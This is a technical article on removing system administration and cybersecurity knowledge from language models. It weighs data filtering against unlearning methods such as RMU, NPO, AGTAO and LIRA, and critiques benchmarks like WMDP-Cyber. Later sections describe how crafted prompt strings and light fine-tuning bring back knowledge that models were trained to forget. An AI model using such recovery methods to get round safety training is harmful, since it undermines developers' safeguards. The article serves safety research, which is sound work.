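# Removing system administration knowledge from AI models: what unlearning and data filtering achieve and what they cost

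## What system administration knowledge is and why it is dual-use

System administration is the work of keeping computers and networks running, which includes installing, configuring, monitoring and repairing software. Large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, learn much of the knowledge this work requires, and engineers use them to do it. Someone who has broken into a machine needs much of the same knowledge, because an intruder also has to find out what software is running and where the useful files are. The knowledge is therefore dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

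To make a model lack some kind of knowledge, developers can keep the material out of its training data or train the finished model to lose it. Researchers have tried both, mostly on hazardous biology and on cybersecurity in general. No public study appears to have targeted system administration knowledge by itself, so any conclusion about it has to rely on results from related fields. How well those results apply depends on what system administration knowledge is like.

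### What an administrator knows

Much of system administration knowledge consists of defaults, the settings a program has before anyone changes them. For example, a computer sorts incoming network connections by port, a number that identifies which program a connection is for. The *Service Name and Transport Protocol Port Number Registry*, the official list kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), assigns port 80 to HTTP, the protocol of the web, so an administrator looking for a web server knows to try that port first. This is only a good guess, since anyone can run a web server on another port. IANA tells administrators to configure their systems based on what they know of the traffic, whether or not a port is on the list.

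Files also have conventional locations, many of them set by the *Filesystem Hierarchy Standard* (2026) on Linux and similar systems. Configuration files, which control how programs operate, go in the directory /etc. Logs, the records that programs keep of their own activity, go in /var/log. The standard's stated purpose is to let software and users "predict the location of installed files and directories", and this predictability makes the knowledge useful. An administrator can open the right file on a server that a colleague set up years ago without searching for it, and so can anyone else who gains access.

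Software also has to store credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. Administrators know where credentials are usually kept because they have to set them, replace them and check that the wrong people cannot read them. The *Filesystem Hierarchy Standard*, for example, lists a password file among the contents of /etc.

System administration also includes routines for inspecting and repairing a machine, such as checking which programs are running, reading log entries from before a crash, and restoring files from a backup. The same standard requires every system to keep available the tools that an experienced maintainer needs "to diagnose and reconstruct a damaged system". Operational knowledge is a convenient name for all the facts and routines for running computer systems, including default settings, service layouts and where software stores credentials.

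### The same steps in a repair and in a break-in

Suppose a company's website is down because the web server will not start. The web server runs as a service, which is a program that works in the background. On most Linux machines, the administrator checks the service's status and recent log lines with systemctl, which MITRE ATT&CK's *System Services* (2025) describes as the main interface to the Linux service manager. Suppose the output shows that port 80 is already in use. The administrator lists the other services and finds a second web server that somebody installed and forgot. After checking the configuration files in /etc to confirm that both servers are set to the same port, the administrator changes one of them and starts the service again. The fix takes five minutes and requires knowing the default port for web servers, where Linux keeps configuration files, and the usual steps for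 troubleshooting a service.

Intruders also list the services on a machine, and the technique has an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. The entry, *System Service Discovery* (2017), last updated in May 2026, names dozens of hacking groups and malicious programs that use the technique, many of them with commands that come with the operating system. Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies tie to the Chinese state, listed running services with a built-in Windows command. Another group, TeamTNT, looked for cloud companies' security services so it could disable them. The commands and their output are the same as in the repair. According to the entry, the technique is hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary features of the system.

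Security specialists call this way of working "living off the land" (LOTL). *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and partners in four countries, describes intruders who use tools already on the machine instead of building their own. Defenders struggle to spot them because administrators use the same tools all day. CISA reports that its red teams, testers who play the attacker, frequently use publicly known techniques of this kind and that defenders rarely detect them. The agencies also blame insecure default configurations, which is another reason that knowing the defaults helps an intruder.

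What separates the repair from the break-in is who is at the keyboard and whether they have permission. Neither is in the text that a model learns from. This arguably makes operational knowledge harder to separate than the usual examples of dual-use computing. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) sets defensive work such as intrusion detection beside the automated exploitation of "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Its argument is that the harmful and the harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so that changes to a model aimed at one spill over into the other. But those tasks do come apart in the end, since a working exploit is a different product from an intrusion alert. With a list of services there is nothing to come apart. (The knowledge is also less dangerous taken alone. Knowing that HTTP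 uses port 80 lets nobody in; it mostly helps an intruder who already has some access.)

Removal could even make systems less safe. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. Similarly, a model that does not know which file holds a program's passwords could not warn an engineer that every user of the machine can read that file.

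### Facts, routines and general skill

"Port 80 is for HTTP" is a fact that fits in one sentence and can be tested with one question. Repairing the web server takes several steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. A more general skill, working out how an unfamiliar system fits together, underlies both and doesn't depend on any particular fact. Someone with this skill reads whatever files are there, tries a command, looks at the result and adjusts. Even the *Filesystem Hierarchy Standard* leaves some details to be discovered on each system. It says that the location of users' home directories varies from site to site, so programs should look it up rather than assume it.

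*DeployBench* (2026) tests something close to the general skill in AI agents, which are models that can run commands and act on the results. The agent gets a fresh Linux machine and must get a piece of research software working on it within a time limit. It may not use Docker, a tool that packages software with everything it needs, and it never sees the scripts that check the result. On some tasks the machine has a graphics processor but no drivers for it. Knowing the conventions helps, but no manual covers every combination of missing parts, so the agent has to find out what the machine lacks.

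Barez and colleagues distinguish capabilities from knowledge, which typically represents localised information such as a particular fact. Capabilities arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, so they are spread across its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A model that has lost a capability may rebuild it from harmless parts. In one of their examples, a model reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts. On this view, isolated facts are the easiest to remove and the general skill of system administration is the hardest. It may be impossible to remove that skill without also removing the ability to do engineering at all.

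Some experimental evidence supports treating facts and routines differently. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents had most affected the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Measuring this exactly would mean retraining the model without a given document and comparing the results, which would take far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would shift if one document counted slightly more in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

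The answer to a factual question was in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to reasoning questions were almost never in the top documents. A document that influenced one reasoning problem tended to have a similar influence on other problems of the same type, and the top documents often showed how to reach a solution, in formulas or in code.

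The reasoning questions were simple mathematics (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), so applying the result to server repair is a guess. If it does apply, deleting the pages that state a fact has a fair chance of removing the fact, but deleting any one page would not remove a routine, because the model generalises it from many examples of similar work. Even for factual questions, the larger model's top-ranked documents lacked the answer in 70% of cases, though Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data and may have missed the source.

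*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports a pilot study in which models received short helpful texts along with each problem. Some texts contained facts, such as definitions and theorems, and others contained procedures, such as ways to break a problem down and check the solution. Both helped, but procedures helped more across tasks and model families. Facts did comparatively well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, probably because a definition is enough to answer some of them. The study didn't test system administration either, but it suggests that a model stripped only of facts would keep the more useful knowledge.

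### How the knowledge gets into a model

Models probably acquire most of their system administration knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents an eight-terabyte corpus that anyone can inspect, and its 30 sources show fairly clearly where this knowledge comes from. They include questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, bug reports and discussions of code changes from GitHub, a large body of open-source code, and the logs of all discussions since 2004 on the chat channels of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. People who ask in public why a service will not start quite likely ask on one of these sites or channels, and code repositories usually include manuals and sample configuration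 files.

Models can learn administration even when nobody set out to teach it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) also describes the Ubuntu logs, but says they were included because conversation between people should be useful to models that end up in chat products. Each document in the logs is one channel's conversation over one day, whatever the topic. A developer who wants to remove the operational knowledge has to find it inside material collected for another purpose.

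After pretraining, many developers add mid-training, a smaller stage on selected data that comes before the model learns to act as an assistant or agent. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a stage that mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, with general text, and that typically uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, say it aims to strengthen chosen abilities, including coding, while preserving the model's foundational ones. A developer who uses mid-training to make a model better at programming may well deepen its operational knowledge too. Developers can also deliberately leave material out, and in 2026 some released models from which they had withheld cyber training.

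Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Developers fine-tune their own models, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, since its parameters are available to download, run and modify. Open-weight models made up over half of the commercially available foundation models in spring 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

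### What removal means, and two tests for it

Data filtering takes chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. For unlearning, researchers prepare a forget set, the examples whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the examples whose knowledge should stay. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, give the ideal outcome: a model that behaves as if it had trained on everything except the forget set. Retraining a large model in that way costs too much, so many methods adjust the existing parameters to minimise

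(loss on the retain set) − λ × (loss on the forget set)

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ sets how hard the method pushes towards forgetting.

Operational knowledge is hard to sort into a forget set and a retain set. A forum answer that explains how to list a machine's services and read their configuration belongs in the forget set because intruders can use it, and in the retain set because engineers need it. If it goes into both with equal weight and λ is 1, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from it. If λ is larger, the model loses the answer for engineers as well as intruders. The formula doesn't determine which use matters more, so somebody has to decide that for each text before training. If they decide badly, removing unwanted knowledge also removes wanted ability, which is usually called collateral damage.

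Removing system administration knowledge from a model succeeds only if the knowledge stays gone and the model performs as well as before on benign engineering work. Meeting only one of these conditions is trivial, since an untrained model meets the first and an unmodified model meets the second.

Shankar and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "gone". A model may merely stop producing the knowledge in answer to ordinary questions, its internal traces of the knowledge may be weaker, or it may be equivalent to a model that never saw the forget set. A good result on a question-and-answer test, such as the widely used multiple-choice benchmark WMDP-Cyber, is possible in all three cases. Removed knowledge can also return through fine-tuning, which is called relearning. This problem is most pressing for open-weight models because their developers cannot control who fine-tunes them.

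Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually check for side effects on benign work with benchmarks of language modelling, instruction-following and world knowledge. A model could keep its scores on these and still be unable to mend a web server. Tests on realistic administrative tasks would be a better check, and such tests exist. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 24,000 trials of network administration on emulated networks, which let them work out the correct answers automatically. The correctness score of one open-weight model with 14 billion parameters ranged from 0.43 to 0.88 depending on the solver, the software set-up through which it tackled the task. A comparison before and after removal therefore has to use the same set-up, and a good one, because with a poor set-up a model can seem to have lost knowledge it still has.

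## How removal and its side effects are measured

Researchers usually test unlearning with separate forget and retain questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% of them did this. In work on cybersecurity, the forget questions usually come from WMDP-Cyber and the retain questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Both use multiple-choice questions, which take little compute to run and are easy to mark, but neither tests much knowledge of system administration.

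### What WMDP-Cyber covers

WMDP-Cyber makes up 1,987 of the 3,668 questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The rest concern biology and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the benchmark's questions, each with four possible answers, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

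The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about a target. In weaponization and vulnerability discovery, the attacker finds a flaw and writes a program, called an exploit, that takes advantage of it. In exploitation, the attacker runs the exploit to get a harmful program onto the target. In post-exploitation, the attacker mostly tries to keep control of the machine without anyone noticing.

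| Part of WMDP-Cyber | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 14% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1% |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 1,242 | 63% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 14% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9% |

Finding flaws gets most of the questions because Li and colleagues consider it the hardest part of most attacks, and one where language models could help a great deal. Many of these questions require a model to read program code or to pick apart network packets, the small units in which computers send data. (An earlier version of the test had 2,225 cyber questions. According to project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, the developers dropped some in April 2024 for being too long, so the oldest published scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.)

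Li and colleagues wrote the benchmark's questions to avoid dangerous information, since publishing it would help attackers. The questions instead test knowledge close to the danger, such as an earlier step or a single component. In their scheme, a model should still know that ransomware is a type of malware, while the hazard is something like the ability to attack a power grid. The benchmark tests knowledge between the two, such as reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. They hoped that a model that lost this intermediate knowledge would also lose the hazardous knowledge. They checked this for biology, where unlearning also removed knowledge covered by a private dataset of especially hazardous material.

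A proxy test only works if the tested knowledge and the unwanted knowledge disappear together. This seems doubtful for operational knowledge, because a model could become useless at reverse engineering and still know the default port of every common database.

The paper has no category for system administration, so its counts don't show exactly what share of the questions cover it. The nearest categories are probably background knowledge, reconnaissance and post-exploitation. Together they make up 24% of the questions, but the share about administration must be much smaller. The post-exploitation questions, for instance, are about hacking frameworks such as Cobalt Strike, and among attack components with both good and bad uses, the benchmark favours those that are mainly offensive.

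The texts that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning suggest that a page on managing Linux services would count as knowledge to keep. For the forget set, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "service enumeration", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and included only passages that scored at least 9. For the retain set, their search terms included "operating systems", "databases" and "systems programming". The forget set's search terms still overlap with administration, since service enumeration, which means finding out which services a machine runs, is also an early step in repairing a web server.

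The researchers did not use this retain set in their own experiments. They used Wikipedia text instead, because their unlearning method worked better when the retain set looked very different from the forget set. That may be sensible for removing weapons knowledge, but it means the training did nothing specifically to protect knowledge of operating systems.

### Tests of what the model keeps

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Li and colleagues reported the overall score and also looked separately at college computer science and computer security, the subjects closest to WMDP-Cyber. They also used MT-Bench, in which another language model grades the answers in a conversation, to check that the unlearned model could still converse.

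The overall MMLU score is a poor guide to damage in any one subject, because even a large loss in one subject changes the overall score so little that it is easy to dismiss as noise. Suppose a model's computer security score falls from 65% to 25%, which is what it would get by guessing. If all 57 subjects count equally, the overall score drops by 0.7 points. If all questions count equally, it drops by about 0.3 points, because computer security has only 100 of roughly 14,000 questions.

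An average score can hide a large loss in one subject. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. With one of the methods, the average MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.5%, and college computer science from 50% to 49%, but computer security fell from 65% to 37%.

It is less clear how much of a drop in the computer security score counts as damage. Some of the questions may depend on the knowledge the developer wanted to remove, in which case a good unlearning method should lower the score. Thaker and colleagues raise this as a general problem with retain sets. College computer science is less affected by this problem, but it is also further from the work of running servers.

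A retain set can also be closer to engineering than Wikipedia or the full MMLU is. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) compared a model's results on WMDP-Cyber with its results on general computing questions. They scored both sets by multiple choice and by how well the model predicted the text of a correct free response. Their unlearning method sharply worsened both measures on the cyber questions and barely affected general computing. This is better evidence that computing knowledge survived than a steady MMLU average would be, though it doesn't show that the model can still carry out computing tasks.

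None of these tests has the model run a command. A coding benchmark would come somewhat closer to engineering, but a model can write a correct function without knowing how any particular server is laid out. Terminal tasks, such as those in *DeployBench* or the network trials of Frigo and colleagues, are closer still. They are good tests of whether the model remains useful but weaker tests of what it remembers. An agent that has forgotten a default setting can often read it from a file on the machine, and a failed task does not show whether the model lacked a fact, a procedure or the general skill.

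### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

k + (1 − k) × 0.25

which means that k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. Dividing k after unlearning by k before it gives

retained share = (score after − 0.25) / (score before − 0.25)

In the experiments of Li, Pan and colleagues, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Corrected for the 25% expected from guessing, the share of knowledge retained is (0.282 − 0.25) / (0.440 − 0.25), or about 17%. Without the correction, the model would seem to have kept 64% (28.2 divided by 44.0). There was also not much to remove, since by the same correction Zephyr-7B knew only about a quarter of the answers before unlearning.

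The 17% figure is quite rough. With 1,987 questions, chance can easily move a score of 28.2% by 2 points in either direction, which puts the retained share between about 6% and 27%. The formula also assumes the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that could always rule out two wrong answers, and then guessed, would score 50%, which the formula treats as full knowledge of a third of the material.

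Subtracting the score expected from guessing also makes the damage in the *AGTAO* comparison easier to see. The model retained 98% of its above-chance score on MMLU as a whole, but 30% on computer security.

Ignorance alone leads to a score of about 25% on four-choice questions, so a score well below that needs another explanation. The model may be avoiding right answers, in which case it still has information about which ones are right. Unlearning may also have broken the way it answers. The usual scoring takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so a damaged model that always favors A would score the percentage of questions whose answer is A.

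In *AGTAO*, gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, left Zephyr-7B with 15% on college computer science, below the 25% expected from guessing. Guessing on 100 questions would give a score that low only about once in a hundred tries. The paper does not explain the result, but the model's MMLU average had also collapsed to 24.7%, so a damaged ability to answer seems more likely than hidden knowledge. The formula for retained share gives −40% here, which is meaningless. For the same reason, a method that pushes WMDP-Cyber far below 25% has not removed more knowledge than one that stops at 25%.

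### Criticism of the benchmarks

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, warned that testing on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues found several papers that had tested unlearning only on WMDP. They consider most unlearning benchmarks too optimistic, mainly because the forget questions and the retain questions are so unrelated. A method can score well just by telling the two kinds apart, but real requests often mix them.

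To show this, they took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's biology forget set. The right answer was still there, so the change should not have mattered. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After unlearning, the model's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to near chance. The unlearning must have made the model fragile, because the original model faced the same altered questions without a similar drop.

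This experiment used a biological term, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a term from system administration. The problem could well be worse in that field. An engineer who asks why a server is slow may paste in a log full of failed login attempts and port scans, and a model that fails when such terms appear would be no help.

Thaker and colleagues also object that benchmarks encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test. One method used a classifier to recognise WMDP questions so that the model would answer them badly. The classifier separated WMDP from MMLU perfectly, but it relied on the topic line that the testing software puts above each question, which tended to include the word "college" for MMLU but not for WMDP. Without that line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, worse than chance. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use several question formats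 and hold some questions back, and that researchers state whom the removal should stop. A method that works against curious users may do nothing against someone who can download the model.

Tests can also overstate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. Many studies have concluded that unlearning is shallow because an attack, such as a specially crafted prompt or a little fine-tuning, brings the knowledge back. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) reply that some attacks may put new knowledge into the model instead of uncovering old knowledge. One attack searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. In earlier work, it had raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Writing down that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and a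 100-token string can hold about 1,500, so the string itself could supply the answers.

The calculation shows only that the answers would fit in the string. The attackers had tuned it on fewer than ten questions, so it seems unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand others. To support the idea that a string could carry answers, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the biology test until it had memorised them, then used it to find a string that raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. But they tuned this string on only seven questions, so it may have drawn out knowledge the model already had, which is what such an attack is meant to do.

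Their results on question formats are more convincing. With the attack string in place, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when it chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote out the answer. The multiple-choice score suggests that the knowledge survived unlearning, while the written-answer score suggests that most of it did not, or at least that the attack failed to bring it out.

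Feng and colleagues also used 100 questions from WMDP-Cyber. They searched for the shortest extra text that would make a model answer correctly, on the theory that a model needing less help has retained more knowledge. When the models only had to choose a letter, the search succeeded slightly less often after each of two unlearning methods than it did with the original model. When the models had to write the answer, the search succeeded less often after one method but tended to succeed more often after the other. The ranking of unlearning methods can therefore depend on the answer format. Feng and colleagues propose that tests add as little information as possible and reflect how people will actually use the model. They tried only a few methods on academic benchmarks, so their results show that tests can mislead, but not how often.

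Some later benchmarks respond to these complaints. *BLUR* (2025) combines topics a model should forget with topics it should retain in a single query, and reports that even simple combinations make unlearning methods fail. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) introduces UNCD-Cyber, a cybersecurity benchmark that draws on cognitive diagnosis, which estimates from a test-taker's answers which concepts they have mastered. The benchmark shows which parts of the knowledge remain instead of giving a single score.

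Common practice has changed less. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still judged a new method by WMDP scores and average MMLU accuracy, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls current solutions immature and asks for clear evaluation standards. Shankar and colleagues think an adequate defence against hazardous knowledge needs a model equivalent to one never trained on it, and neither WMDP nor the other leading benchmarks can certify that equivalence.

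### No test for operational knowledge

No public benchmark or forget set appears to be limited to system administration facts. UNCD-Cyber is finer-grained than WMDP-Cyber, but it also covers cybersecurity as a whole.

Few WMDP-Cyber questions can depend on default settings or the usual locations of configuration files, so a low score does not show that a model has forgotten them, nor does a steady score on MMLU's computing subjects show that it still knows them. The retained share for operational knowledge is unknown for every published method, because calculating it would require scores on suitable questions from before and after the removal.

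Answers to questions about system administration would be hard to interpret, though the questions would not be hard to write. WMDP's questions are mainly about offensive knowledge, so that a model can lose that knowledge without becoming less useful to defenders. Even so, Li and colleagues think the biology questions are a better basis for unlearning than the cyber ones, because most cybersecurity knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. Nearly all system administration knowledge helps both, so a correct answer would count both as a failure to remove knowledge and as a success in keeping it.

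## Unlearning after training and the damage to computing knowledge

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model on the forget set and the retain set to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still handles the forget set well, so pushing it down damages the model's grasp of those texts. The retain loss rises when the model gets worse at the retain set, and so holds other knowledge in place. With a small weight α the model forgets quickly and loses a lot besides, and with a very large one it barely changes. (The formula with λ given earlier is the case where the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed, and α is 1/λ.)

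### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

In training, a model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next in a passage, and its loss for that token is −log p. The training software then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Ordinary training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the opposite direction on the forget set, so the model predicts those texts worse after each step.

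Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. It increases the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p. In ordinary training, this shrinks to nothing as the model learns, but in gradient ascent p falls and 1 − p rises towards 1, so the method pushes hardest once the model has already forgotten. This also damages other knowledge that depends on the same parameters, which is probably why gradient ascent alone brought Zephyr-7B down to chance on the whole of MMLU. Adding a prediction loss on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference, protected the MMLU average but not the computer security score.

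Negative preference optimization (NPO) builds in a brake by comparing the model with a copy of the original. Take an unwanted answer to some prompt, and let r be the probability that the model now gives this answer, divided by the probability that the original gave it. Li, Zhang and colleagues write the NPO loss with a logistic function, and it simplifies to

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

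where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As the model forgets, r falls towards 0 and so does the loss, which cannot go below zero. Differentiating the loss shows how hard NPO pushes compared with gradient ascent:

relative push = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

This is 1 at the start, so the two methods begin identically. Once the unwanted answer has become a hundred times less likely, the push has fallen to 2% of its original strength with β = 1, but only to 77% with β = 0.1, so a small β weakens the push later.

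On Zephyr-7B, NPO's brake on unlearning seems to have been too strong. The WMDP-Cyber score fell only from 44.0% to 43.2%, and the computer security score stayed at 65%. Computing knowledge survived because NPO removed hardly anything. But on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, NPO without a retain loss reduced a Llama 2 model's general usefulness from 0.59 to 0.00 on the benchmark's own scale. NPO's behavior evidently depends a lot on its settings and on the material.

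### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on the inside of the model instead of its predictions. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU tries to make these activations useless for the forget set and leave them alone for the retain set. Its two losses are

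forget loss = average over forget texts of (1/n_f) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain texts of (1/n_r) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

Here t is a token, and Σ sums over all the tokens in a text. A forget text has n_f tokens and a retain text has n_r, so dividing by these numbers gives an average per token. M_updated(t) stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) for those at the same layer of an untouched copy of the original model. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed, and c is a number that sets how far along this direction the activations should go. The double bars with the small 2 denote the squared distance between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the squared differences between their matching entries.

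For example, suppose that a layer had two activations instead of thousands, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target c·u would be (6, 8). A forget-set token with activations (1, 2) would add 25 + 36 = 61 to the sum, and training would change the parameters to bring its activations closer to (6, 8), whatever the token meant. A retain-set token would add nothing as long as its activations did not change.

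The total loss is again the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. Li, Pan and colleagues set α between 350 and 1,600 and trained for at most 500 batches of text. They applied the loss at an early layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B) and changed only that layer and the two before it. In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, the activations on hazardous text grew very large after about 200 steps, and the later layers could not process them properly. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction typical of a novice in the subject, but the researchers found that the effect came from the size of the activations, so they switched to a random direction.

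They removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from three models. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

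After the correction for guessing, the models kept between 16% and 21% of their WMDP-Cyber knowledge. They kept 50%, 36% and 60% respectively of their knowledge of computer security, which was not meant to be removed. Their average MMLU scores fell by at most two points. Older methods removed less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage to general knowledge. LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent, left Zephyr-7B with scores of 39.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 44.7% on MMLU, and the lowest possible score for conversation.

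### Why the neighbouring subject suffers

Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much. They attribute this to the Wikipedia retain set, which does not show the boundary between hazardous and ordinary security knowledge.

This causes damage because a tutorial on getting past a firewall and a manual on configuring one use many of the same words in similar contexts, so an early layer probably gives them similar activations. A parameter change that moves the tutorial's activations a long way will tend to move the manual's too. The model could learn to separate the two texts if the retain loss penalised damage to the manual's activations. But the retain loss is computed on Wikipedia articles about other topics, which resemble neither text, so it can stay low even when the model can no longer read the manual.

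If this is right, damage should shrink with distance from the forget set, and in these experiments it does. In biology, Zephyr-7B's score on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, but its score on college biology only fell from 68.1% to 63.2%. In computing, the drop in computer security was far larger than any change in college computer science. The researchers also measured Yi-34B's activations on computing texts they had collected as a retain set but not used for training, and the size of these activations stayed close to what it was before unlearning.

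The texts in that last measurement are about as close to system administration as anything in the experiment, so the result is encouraging for engineers but less so for anyone who hopes that unlearning hacking will also remove operational knowledge.

### Newer methods on the same benchmark

In *AGTAO* (the method is also written AGT-AO), Li, Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage by watching for conflicts between the two losses. At each step they work out the direction in which the forget loss would move the parameters and the direction in which the retain loss would move them. If the angle between the two is more than 90 degrees, the losses are working against each other, and the method adds a penalty of

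((1 − cos) / 2)^γ

where cos is the cosine of the angle and γ controls the strength of the penalty. The cosine is −1 when the directions are exactly opposite, which makes the penalty 1, its largest value. If the angle is 90 degrees or less there is no penalty. On TOFU, leaving this part out lowered the model's general usefulness from 0.59 to 0.39. The method also disturbs the activations during training in whatever way most undermines the unlearning, so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. It does this only once training has settled down.

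These are the results for Zephyr-7B, again as accuracy in per cent:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU, all subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.0 | 58.1 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.7 | 15 | 24 |
| Gradient difference | 29.9 | 57.5 | 49 | 37 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 57.2 | 47 | 65 |
| Projected-gradient unlearning | 32.5 | 57.8 | 50 | 62 |
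| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 49 | 45 |
| Latent adversarial training | 26.4 | 55.9 | 50 | 46 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 51 | 68 |

On college computer science, the model scores between 47% and 51% after every method except gradient ascent, and a four-point gap on 100 questions means little. The methods differ much more on computer security. Gradient difference, RMU and latent adversarial training each lowered the score by around 20 points or more, while projected-gradient unlearning, which restricts the direction of the updates, lowered it by 3 points but left more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

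AGTAO is the exception. It brought WMDP-Cyber down to chance and left the computer security score slightly higher than before. If that result holds, losing the neighbouring subject is a weakness of particular methods rather than an unavoidable effect of unlearning. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters and only 100 questions on computer security, the subject that matters most here. The comparison with RMU may also be unfair. RMU's scores match those of Li, Pan and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably copied from a model that had also unlearned biology.

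To unlearn a domain with LIRA (Latent Instruction Representation Alignment), Easley and Farquhar first train a classifier to detect questions about that domain from activations two thirds of the way through the model. They then train the middle layers so that the classifier labels these questions harmless, while a retain loss keeps answers to benign questions close to the original model's. The model may learn a new way to represent the unwanted questions, so they retrain the classifier and repeat the process. RMU pushes activations in a random direction, whereas LIRA makes the activations for dangerous questions resemble those for ordinary ones before they reach the layers that produce the answer.

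Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, dropped from 58% to 37% on WMDP-Cyber. Its MMLU score and its prediction loss on answers to benign computing questions did not measurably change. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. RMU lowered Gemma's multiple-choice score about as far, but raised the loss on written answers to the questions targeted for unlearning much less. After RMU, the model's answers often contained nonsense.

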